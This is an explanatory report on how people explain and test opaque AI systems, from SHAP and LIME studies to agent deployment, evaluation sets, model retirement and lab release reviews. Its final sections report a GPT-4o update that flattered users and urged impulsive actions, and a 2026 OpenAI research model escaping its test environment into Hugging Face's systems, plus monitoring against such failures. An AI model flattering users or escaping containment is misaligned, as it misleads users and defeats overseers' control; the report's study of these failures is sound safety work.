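Another team offered a guarantee instead of an explanation. It restricted its model so that a better grade or test result could never lower a person's score. People could understand this guarantee without following the model's calculations, and it applied to every case, whereas a LIME explanation covers only one.

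### Charts that data scientists misread

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 data scientists at a large technology company used these tools to examine a model that predicted incomes from 1994 US census data. The researchers had altered the data to imitate common problems. For example, they changed the age to 38, the average, for 10 per cent of the people who earned more than $50,000, which made the model's predictions rise sharply at that age. Six participants used an additive model, in which people can read each input's contribution directly, and five used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees.

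On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Four questioned the jump at age 38. Only one spotted that the job categories "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were duplicates. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools for being popular and free for anyone to use.

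Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Only about a third of all respondents gave a neutral or low rating for readiness. When asked what the score in a chart of a single prediction meant, 5.6 per cent described it accurately and 55 per cent did not understand it at all. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. Respondents with more machine-learning experience were less willing to deploy the model.

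Everyone in the survey had a tool, so the survey could not show whether people would have done better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and asked each group the same five multiple-choice questions about the same census data and a model trained on it.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
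|---|---|---|
| No ready-made tool | 59.2% | 19.7 minutes |
| Additive model with charts | 44.2% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 minutes |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 minutes |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 minutes |

Each question had five answers, two of them correct, so guessing would have scored 40 per cent. The groups with tools scored barely higher, though many of their members chose a wrong answer because the chart made it look obvious, not because they were guessing. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the tendency to settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of considering all the information. They had expected interactive features to make people think harder, but the groups with those features reported more effort and gave no better answers.

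The group without a ready-made tool could still get explanations by writing code or clicking on hints, some of which contained the charts or the code for them. It used about twice as many hints as the two groups that had only charts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a ready-made chart discourages people from investigating than that the chart contains nothing useful. The participants were also answering questions about somebody else's data for a $25 gift card, and a team might look harder at its own model just before launch.

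### Explaining an eye scan to a patient

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied what happens when developers have to explain a model to people who, unlike data scientists, are not trained to read these charts. The 194 participants were graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning, where 63 per cent of students had experience in data science and 51 per cent in software engineering, including internships.

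The students received a model for a hypothetical device that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each student spent about eight hours on a general explanation of the system and an explanation of a single diagnosis, both of which had to comply with a written policy.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 124 students one of six versions of the policy. Every version had a sentence asking for clear explanations in plain language, and some added a detailed list of requirements. Some versions said the purpose was better collaboration between people and AI, some said it was respect for people's dignity, and some gave no purpose. These differences had little effect. Nearly all the students used a standard tool to highlight parts of the eye image, often without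 saying what the highlighting meant. One printed the Shapley values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

In the second experiment, 70 students had to follow the detailed policy, and their grades depended on it. They met more of its requirements, but only 20 per cent stated which personal data the device used, and 47 per cent told people how to report misuse or harm. Their explanations of single diagnoses were hardly easier to understand. The researchers judged that 88 per cent required machine-learning expertise in the first experiment and 86 per cent in the second. Across both experiments, only four of these explanations met the policy's reading level, that of a 13- or 14-year-old. The one significant improvement in quality was that more students considered how people would use the device, for example by telling patients what to do next.

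Enforcement may not be the only reason for that. The second experiment took place in a different semester, and the researchers told students to write for nurses and patients, whereas the first group had chosen their own audience. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on nurses and patients. Real developers might be able to ask a nurse what would help, which the students could not easily do. But some students showed little interest in the task, and one wrote that engineers should spend "more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation".

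A handout that Nahar and colleagues considered suitable told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what it could lead to, and advised urgent treatment by a specialist. It did this without LIME or Shapley values. Clinical professionals they consulted wanted even less technical detail than the best handouts contained. The nurses at Duke had likewise managed with the patient's chart.

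The 2026 version of the paper still describes explanation tools as mainly a debugging aid for developers. It cites Bhatt and colleagues' interviews and Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study for this, so it adds no newer evidence about how firms use the tools.

### Explanations between people

The three cases that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied are more encouraging, partly because much of the explaining took place in conversation. They build on a 2009 framework that has three possible gaps between a model, its user and reality. They divide users into data scientists and domain experts, which brings the number of possible gaps to six.

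The researchers identified three mechanisms that narrowed the gaps in projects at an Australian state tax office, an Australian hospital and a large US company. The tax office wanted to predict who would fail to pay land tax, the hospital wanted to detect sepsis in its emergency waiting room, and the company had to check the safety documents of about 80,000 new contractors a year.

One of these is called *developing a shared understanding*. A manager at the tax office explained each stage of debt collection to the data scientists. In return, the project team explained to tax staff how the model worked and warned them not to send letters automatically, even when it predicted a 90 per cent chance that someone would fall into debt.

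*Discovering new domain knowledge* happens when a model's results make experts reconsider what they believed. The tax office noticed that some people under 35 had not paid despite several letters, and realised they might have moved. It switched to email, and more of them paid on time. At the US company, an expert who had written the criteria for judging safety documents took part in a blind test against an early version of the model. When the expert disputed a result, a data scientist pointed to the relevant words in the document, and the expert admitted the mistake.

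*Shaping domain workflows* means building explanations into people's daily work. The company's tool shows whether a contractor's document meets each requirement and highlights the words behind that assessment. Reviewers can check those words in the original document and overrule the tool. The data scientists use these corrections to retrain the model.

One of the explanations deserves more suspicion than the researchers give it, because it covers only part of the system. The tax office combined the results of a neural network and a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, but used only the forest's most important features to explain the combined result. Suppose the network gives a taxpayer a 90 per cent risk, the forest gives 40 per cent, and the system averages them to 65. The forest's features explain the 40 per cent but not the network's 90 per cent, which contributes most of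 the combined score.

The study is based on 15 interviews with 11 people, mostly developers and managers. The hospital's system had only reached the end of its pilot. The study shows how explanations can change what people know, but it did not measure whether their decisions improved.

### Is poor fit to blame?

Defenders of explanation tools can reply that the tools fail because teams use them for the wrong task or audience, and that explanations after the fact can work when they suit the user. Bhatt and colleagues advise organisations to decide who needs an explanation, ask those people what they want to know, and find out how they will use the answer. A list of pixel values is a poor explanation for a patient, and Nahar and colleagues found that developers rarely noticed such problems in their own work.

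The more successful cases support this reply. Engineers could compare the heat map with the driver's face, and reviewers could compare the highlighted words with the contractor's document. Both explanations pointed people to evidence they could check, much as the Danish signature model pointed case workers to a document. The census charts didn't point to anything as easy to check, and people had to work out for themselves why the age of 38 mattered.

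The 2024 experiment is the best evidence against the reply. Kaur and colleagues tested practitioners, one of the main groups these tools are made for, on questions based on common uses of the tools. Practitioners did worse with each of the four tools than with no ready-made tool. The reply could still be right if a different design would have worked, but it can't be refuted if every failure counts as poor fit. A team can test its own case by planting known faults in a copy of its data, giving the tool to half of its reviewers, and comparing how many faults each half finds in the same time.

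Even a tool that suited the task perfectly would still have limits. The chart with the jump at 38 described the model correctly, because the model had learned that pattern. The error was in the data, and a faithful explanation of the model could not show that. To find it, someone had to ask why 38-year-olds would earn so much more than people of 37 or 39.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also note that their findings apply mainly to organisations with a say in how their system is built, which may not include those that buy a ready-made chatbot. Such a buyer could still use a method like LIME for a narrow task. For example, if a language model sorted complaints into five queues, the buyer could delete words from a complaint and see which deletions changed the queue. If the same model wrote a letter, there would be no single score to divide among the inputs, so the buyer would first have to choose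 what to explain about the letter, such as why it gives a particular deadline.

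## How do teams build on language models and agents they cannot inspect?

A team that rents a language model has few ways to stop it from putting the wrong deadline in a letter. The supplier keeps the weights and the training data, so the team cannot adjust the weights or search the data for the cause. The team can rewrite the instructions sent with each case, change which documents the model receives, add ordinary code that checks dates, or try another model. It has to try these options and compare the letters to find out which works, and the supplier may change the model in the meantime.

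### Steering by written instructions

The instructions, usually called a prompt, are plain text. For the letters, the prompt might tell the model to quote a deadline only if it appears in the case file, and to leave anything about court proceedings to a case worker. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a prompt a "behavioural specification" because it sets out what the model should do and produce. But a newer model may follow the same sentence more strictly or interpret a vague phrase differently, so the team cannot tell from the prompt alone what the model will do.

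Many products need several prompts. To answer one question from a user, a product may send separate requests to a language model to run a safety check, work out what the user wants, rewrite the question, write an answer from retrieved documents, and format the answer. If all five steps use the same rented model, a change to that model affects all of them at once.

### Agents in production in 2025

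Agents are language models that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a database search or an email program. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied teams whose agents already had users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or on trial. Respondents could skip questions, so the main findings come from samples of different sizes:

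| Finding | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| The team relies on people to evaluate outputs | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| The team uses models as supplied, without further training | 14 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team uses closed models | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent follows a workflow that the team laid out in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |

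The 74 per cent figure comes from only 31 responses, so its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random. The researchers instead recruited through their professional networks and events linked to the University of California, Berkeley. The figures describe what some fairly engaged teams were doing in 2025, and are not reliable estimates for the whole industry.

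In interviews, teams explained the choices behind the figures. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The team fixed the order of its stages, so it always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model does the work within each stage. Another agent investigates faults in computer systems and can only write reports for engineers, not change anything. These limits are a form of envelopment. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated test environment with automatic checks.

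Teams mostly chose closed models because those worked best when they tried them. The cost was small compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers whose time the agents saved. Few teams trained a model further on their own examples, partly because they would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier replaced the model. Even teams that relied on prompts could become tied to an old version. One team kept older models running alongside newer ones because its prompts, code and evaluations depended on how the old models behaved, and an upgrade could break the agent's workflow.

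Prompts can also become hard to understand. About half of the deployed agents had prompts of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but 12 per cent had prompts of more than 10,000. According to the interviews, long prompts tend to grow as teams add exceptions and policies. A later team may not understand why a sentence is in the prompt and may be reluctant to remove it, as with an inherited threshold of 0.83.

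### Ten steps or fifty?

Errors add up over an agent's steps as they do along the Danish agency's chain of small programs, which helps to explain why teams keep runs short. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time, errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps correctly is

P(n) = 0.98ⁿ

which is about 82 per cent for ten steps and 36 per cent for fifty. To complete fifty steps as reliably as ten, the agent would have to cut its error rate per step from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

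Regular checks also save work. If a person checks every ten steps and has the agent redo any block with a mistake, each block takes about 1.2 attempts on average, so the agent needs about 61 steps to complete fifty correct ones. If the person checks only at the end, the whole run takes about 2.7 attempts on average, or 137 steps. Both figures assume the person catches every mistake.

Real agents don't fit this model exactly. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start may get every later step wrong, so errors are not independent. Agents can also recover from errors. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as one word. Several models searched for the two-word name, found nothing and reported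 that the shop did not sell those cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found nothing at first, then searched by product name. If an agent that errs on 2 per cent of steps corrects half its errors, its chance of completing fifty steps rises from 36 to about 61 per cent.

In December 2025 the best model in that test failed about 40 per cent of the tasks. Ritchie and colleagues, who work for the data vendor Surge AI, concluded that the ten-step limit reflected real limitations in the models. Models have improved greatly since then, so the failure rate is now mainly of historical interest.

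### Longer runs, less frequent approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest uninterrupted runs (the top 0.1 per cent) went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median run stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it harder work.

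New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. However, people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

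Anthropic later reported that the share of GitHub projects showing signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Programming suits long agent runs unusually well because an agent can run its code and see whether the tests pass. Pan and colleagues found that most other agents had no such quick check. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance, for example, might go unnoticed until a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money.

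Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. These estimates are rough because Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could see separate actions but not the customers' whole systems. Since customers cannot inspect the model and the supplier often cannot see what they have built around it, neither may have all the information needed to explain a failure.

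Better average performance does not necessarily make an agent more predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of their twelve measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If p is its success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is

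C = (2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Imagine two agents that each succeed 80 per cent of the time. The first always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80 per cent chance on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. A team can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but the second may fail tomorrow at a task it completed today. It has only a 33 per cent chance of completing the same task five times in a row.

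### A score of 4.6 out of ten

Teams need to know how often their product fails and what to change when it does. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how they test. Most of them built products on rented models, at organisations ranging from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", in which they tried the product informally and judged whether the answers felt right. The designer of a creative-writing assistant did this quite systematically, running similar prompts for different characters, judging whether each reply sounded like that character, and recording marks out of ten in a huge spreadsheet.

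Seventeen of the 19 participants struggled to turn their results into improvements, a problem that van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is little help if nobody knows what caused it. A young Black woman who tested another team's chatbot found it patronising. The developers had not noticed this and took it seriously, but they could not tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona or reply length.

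A third participant asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well the documents it retrieves support its answers. The best reply was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Opacity is a poor excuse here, because a team can decide in advance what score would stop a release without knowing how the model works.

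Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement may be a necessary way of working with language models, not a stopgap until better measures exist. This is convincing for humour or tone, where people reasonably disagree, but less so for a deadline, which is either right or wrong. Their evidence is also self-reported, so some people may have tested more or less carefully than they described.

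### Changing anything changes everything

Finding the cause was difficult even before language models. In 2015 Sculley and colleagues described how the parts of a machine-learning system become entangled, so that "changing anything changes everything". In a spam filter, adding a new word can shift the weights of many other words the next time the model is trained. In a product built on a language model, the prompt, the model, the document search and the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) all affect one another.

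Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time, record the effect, and then keep or reverse the change. This usually makes it clear what caused an improvement, but it can miss changes that only work together. Suppose a team tries a new prompt and new search settings and gets these invented shares of correct answers:

| | Old search settings | New search settings |
|---|---|---|
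| Old prompt | 80% | 77% |
| New prompt | 76% | 88% |

Each change alone makes the results worse, so a team that tested them separately would reverse both and never reach 88 per cent. Testing every combination would find this pair, but ten settings with two options each have 1,024 combinations. A sensible compromise is to test most changes separately and test combinations only where two parts clearly depend on each other. For instance, telling the model to quote exactly may work only if the search returns long enough passages.

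A team can also narrow down the cause of a particular error without looking inside the model. If a letter gives the wrong deadline, a developer can skip the search and give the model the correct page from the case file. If the deadline is then right in repeated attempts, the search was probably at fault. If it is still wrong, the prompt or the model is more likely at fault.

### When experts are in short supply

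Developers may not be able to judge the quality of answers in a field they don't know. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a three-person team at a private US university dealt with this while developing a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One researcher joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 and recorded 70.8 hours of observation. The team trained its model further, so it had more control over the model than most firms that rent one, but it still needed experts to say what good advice looked like.

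The developers first hoped to record real consultations between lecturers and the university's teaching experts. They gave up because recording might have discouraged lecturers from speaking openly. They then staged a few conversations, but the transcripts took too long to clean up. Finally, they built a program that played a lecturer asking for help, and 18 paid experts typed replies to it. This produced more than 130 conversations. One expert could manage only two or three at a time because the problems became repetitive.

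The team wanted another language model to score the chatbot's answers, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Experts helped write the scoring criteria in three 90-minute workshops. Some found it hard to remember that they were there to improve the criteria, not the chatbot. The team then asked experts to rate whole conversations, but this was so tedious that the developers took over, confident they had learned how the experts would judge.

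The scores were not always consistent, and the technical lead called the judge "kind of a black box". The team now needed a reason to trust the judge too, a problem Durán and Jongsma had raised about programs that explain other programs. The developers adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to people's. A stronger test would be to have experts score new answers without seeing the judge's scores, and then compare the two sets of scores.

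The technical lead also suspected that a criterion was unimportant if nearly every answer got a perfect score on it. This makes sense when a team is choosing between two models, because such a criterion cannot separate them. It would be a mistake when the team wants to detect future faults. Even if every version so far has given correct deadlines, a deadline test is still useful because the next version may fail it.

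### From a complaint to a test case

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test cases that a team uses to check a model's behaviour before and after each change. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal set with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Teams that built such sets usually began with a few questions and trusted answers, then added cases from real use.

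Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who worked in a similar way. When users reported a problem, the developers usually added a rule to the prompt and looked at a few outputs to see whether it had helped. One said that "gut feeling" mattered most in the end, and that formal human review was possible only about once a month. Lee and Kahng built a tool in which every failure also becomes a test case. Their example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions. If the failure came from a customer's complaint, the cycle would go like this:

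1. A customer complains that the chatbot would not explain how to look after a credit score while applying for jobs.
2. A developer finds the conversation, marks the refusal as wrong and writes down why: the bank should answer questions about credit scores even if the customer mentions employment.
3. The developer tests the reason on similar questions, such as one about credit scores and renting a flat, and records what the chatbot should do with each.
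4. The developer adds a rule about credit scores to the prompt.
5. The team runs the old and new prompts on the whole evaluation set and compares the answers.
6. The complaint and the similar questions stay in the set, so the team will notice if a later change brings the fault back.

The team should also include a question the chatbot ought to refuse, such as how to write a CV. Otherwise the chatbot could pass every new test even if a badly worded rule made it answer anything about jobs.

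Lee and Kahng tested their tool with 16 people recruited through university mailing lists, who wrote prompts for moderating online comments. In ten-minute sessions, participants collected an average of 14 test cases with the tool and eight without it. They then labelled 20 other comments. Prompts written with the tool scored 0.69 out of 1 for agreement with these labels, compared with 0.56 for prompts written without it. But the tool also suggested wording for the prompts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the additional test cases.

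Testing on separate comments was important because a prompt rewritten to fix a particular case will usually pass that case. A team should hold some complaints back from the people who write the prompts. It should also test a random sample of ordinary cases, because some errors don't lead to complaints. Someone who misses an appeal because a letter gave too late a deadline will probably complain, but someone who hurried to meet a deadline that was too early may never find out.

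A growing evaluation set costs more to run. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) examines how many questions a team could leave out, using 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The most accurate method chose each question based on earlier results. With 200 questions, 38.5 per cent of the full set, its estimates differed from the full score by about one percentage point on average. The team nevertheless chose fixed subsets with a balanced mix of difficulty because they were simpler to operate. Teams should still run their most important cases every time, because a subset can estimate the overall score well and yet omit a deadline case that has just broken.

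### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can change a model without changing the address that customers' software sends requests to. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists the model's weights, its safety policies and the computer systems that run it among the things that may change. The model may then become less accurate, refuse requests it used to accept, or return text in a format the customer's software cannot read. The paper cites an early example from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent in three months. Correct code can fail that test if, say, the model adds formatting marks around it, but a product that runs the code automatically would still break.

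One defence against model changes is version pinning, which means requesting a specific version by name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of "gpt-4o", a name the supplier can point to newer versions over time, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refers to one fixed version. A team that uses the general name may find that its product behaves differently even though nobody has changed its code. Pinning usually lets the team decide when to move to a new version, until the supplier switches the old one off.

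In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82 per cent came after the shutdown date, and the median delay was 39 days. Some of these delays were harmless. Of the late changes that people checked by hand, 40 per cent repaired something that had stopped working and 45 per cent mentioned no failure. Many of the projects may be hobbies, but the most popular ones were just as likely to be late.

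Longer notice seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. When developers replaced Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 per cent of the changes were late, compared with only 13 per cent for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. But developers had to rewrite code for that service, which may have made them plan ahead. For an OpenAI model with 183 days' notice, 97 per cent of changes were late.

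In 94 per cent of cases, developers had written the model's name directly into the program instead of a settings file. Most replacements were still small. The median change added six lines to a product that used only prompts, but nearly 700 to one that depended on a specially trained model. This supports the decision of some teams in Pan and colleagues' study to avoid further training because of upgrades.

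A retired model usually produces an obvious error, but a program can hide it. Kim describes an app for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model stopped working, because the app's own code supplied that answer when a request failed. Users might have blamed the model, but any developer who read the code could have found the cause. Only 4.5 per cent of the code changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, which tests whether a change has broken something that used to work. More teams may have run such tests without mentioning them.

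### Moving to a new version

Suppliers test their models before release, but they sometimes miss serious faults and cannot check every customer's product. A team therefore needs to run its own regression tests before it accepts a new version. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic "compatibility gates" that block an update until it meets the team's standards. For the complaint letters, a gate might allow a slight drop in the score for tone but reject any version that gets a deadline wrong. The paper does not claim to show how many faults these gates prevent.

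A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run is not enough to evaluate it. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a tool for testing agents, cites research that found single-run evaluations unreliable. Suppose an evaluation set has 200 cases and the model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each. If the team runs the set twice with no changes, about 18 cases will pass the first time and fail the second. A developer who compares one run of the old version with one run of the new could mistake such failures for faults in the new version and waste days looking for the cause.

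Running each case five times makes real faults easier to recognise. If a case has a 90 per cent chance of passing each run, the chance that it passes at most once in five runs is about 1 in 2,000. A case that falls from five passes to one therefore suggests that the new version is probably worse at it. The team should look at such cases separately, because an unchanged average can hide them. If 14 kinds of letter improve and 14 get worse, the overall score may stay the same even though some people now receive worse letters.

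Even a good evaluation set will miss some faults, so teams can release a new version in stages. Suppose an organisation sends 10,000 letters a day, and the new version makes a serious mistake in one letter in 200. Switching completely would produce 50 faulty letters a day. Using the new version for only 5 per cent of letters would reduce that to two or three, but would also make the fault harder to notice. Staff who read one letter in ten would take about four days on average to find the first mistake. If they read all 500 letters from the new version, they would probably find one on the first day.

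Agents need more care because they act as well as write. A team can safely have two versions draft the same letter and compare the drafts, but if two agents update the same company's register entry, one may overwrite or duplicate the other's change. The new agent should first work on a copy of the register or have read-only access. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released agents inside their own organizations first, where mistakes did less harm and experts were close by.

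A staged release also depends on being able to return all the letters to the old version if the new one fails, which is possible only while the supplier still runs the old version. A team with 60 days' notice therefore has to adjust its prompts, run its tests and finish the release within those 60 days if it wants to keep that fallback.

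## How do AI laboratories release models they do not fully understand?

The developers of a language model have the weights and training data that their customers lack, but they still cannot trace why the model wrote one sentence and not another. In Burrell's terms, the model is opaque to them because of its scale, not because of secrecy. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore decide whether to release a model mostly by how it behaves in tests, and both have published accounts of a time when the tests missed something.

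### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and was withdrawing it by 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

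OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. The last stage of training works by scoring. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training program makes highly rated answers more likely. In simplified form, the total score of an answer is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where each r is the rating from one signal and each w is the weight that OpenAI gives it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

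In an invented example, someone asks about quitting a job to sell homemade candles. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal is weighted 0.9 and approval 0.1, the candid answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, although nobody decided that the model should flatter people. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

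Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on people who might misuse the model. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly report flattery. No test in the release process measured flattery, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discourages it. The company released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the unease of some staff, and later called this "the wrong call".

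The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-ups, preferences between pairs of answers and how people used the model. A model that has just been trained to win approval will probably get more of it from users, whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering. Like the list of features at DeepNetwork, the trial was a check that a poor model could also pass.

The weight the testers' unease deserved is harder to judge. If testers think every update feels slightly off, their objection to one update means little, and OpenAI's account doesn't include how often they had been right before. A laboratory could check how often its testers are right by having them write down their objections before each launch and comparing these with later complaints.

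OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the update. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It did all this before working out the cause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first statement short on detail, but he compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

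OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to announce even subtle updates, and said it had not announced this one because it expected few people to notice.

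### Three faults outside the weights

In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's model, Claude, was giving worse answers. Anthropic at first found it hard to tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It eventually traced them to three faults in the software that runs the model, which it described that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a series of poor answers while others got none.

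On 25 August a faulty setting on one type of chip gave high probabilities to words that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got replies with Thai characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious errors.

The remaining fault was in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks at random from the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that their program sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they deployed a rewrite that they believed had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding this deeper fault. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent after "The capital of France is" and the program drops that word, it has to choose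 from the remaining 3 per cent.

The faults were hard to find even though engineers could read all the code involved. The last one appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests a chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were switched on. Each fault produced different symptoms on different systems. Privacy rules limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, so they often could not examine the answers users complained about. Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

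A test could easily miss the routing error. Suppose the model normally answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, but only 40 per cent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8 per cent of requests are affected, the overall score falls by 0.32 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. To distinguish the drop from chance, Anthropic would have needed about 125,000 questions before the change and the same number after it. If 16 per cent of requests were affected, the score would fall by 6.4 points and 1,000 questions would be enough, as long as the test ran through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

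Anthropic also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models as late as 12 September. Engineers never managed to reproduce the sampling fault in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too. Pinning a version of Claude did not protect customers, because the weights had stayed the same throughout.

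### Review before each stage

By 2026 a faulty model could do harm before anyone outside the laboratory had used it. In July of that year, an OpenAI research model got out of its isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its rules, which it set out that November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists what the company mainly relies on at each stage:

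| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External | The public and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means making a model behave as its developers intend. Classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most capable models without live internet access. It loosens these limits as it learns more about a model, which is a form of envelopment.

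Before staff use a model on real work, OpenAI tests its alignment and checks how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. Some tests look for particular failures, such as the model getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past programming work to see how the new model tends to behave. Once the model passes, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so using it reveals more about its behaviour but also carries more risk. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused staff access to a model after their use of it revealed failures that evaluations had missed.

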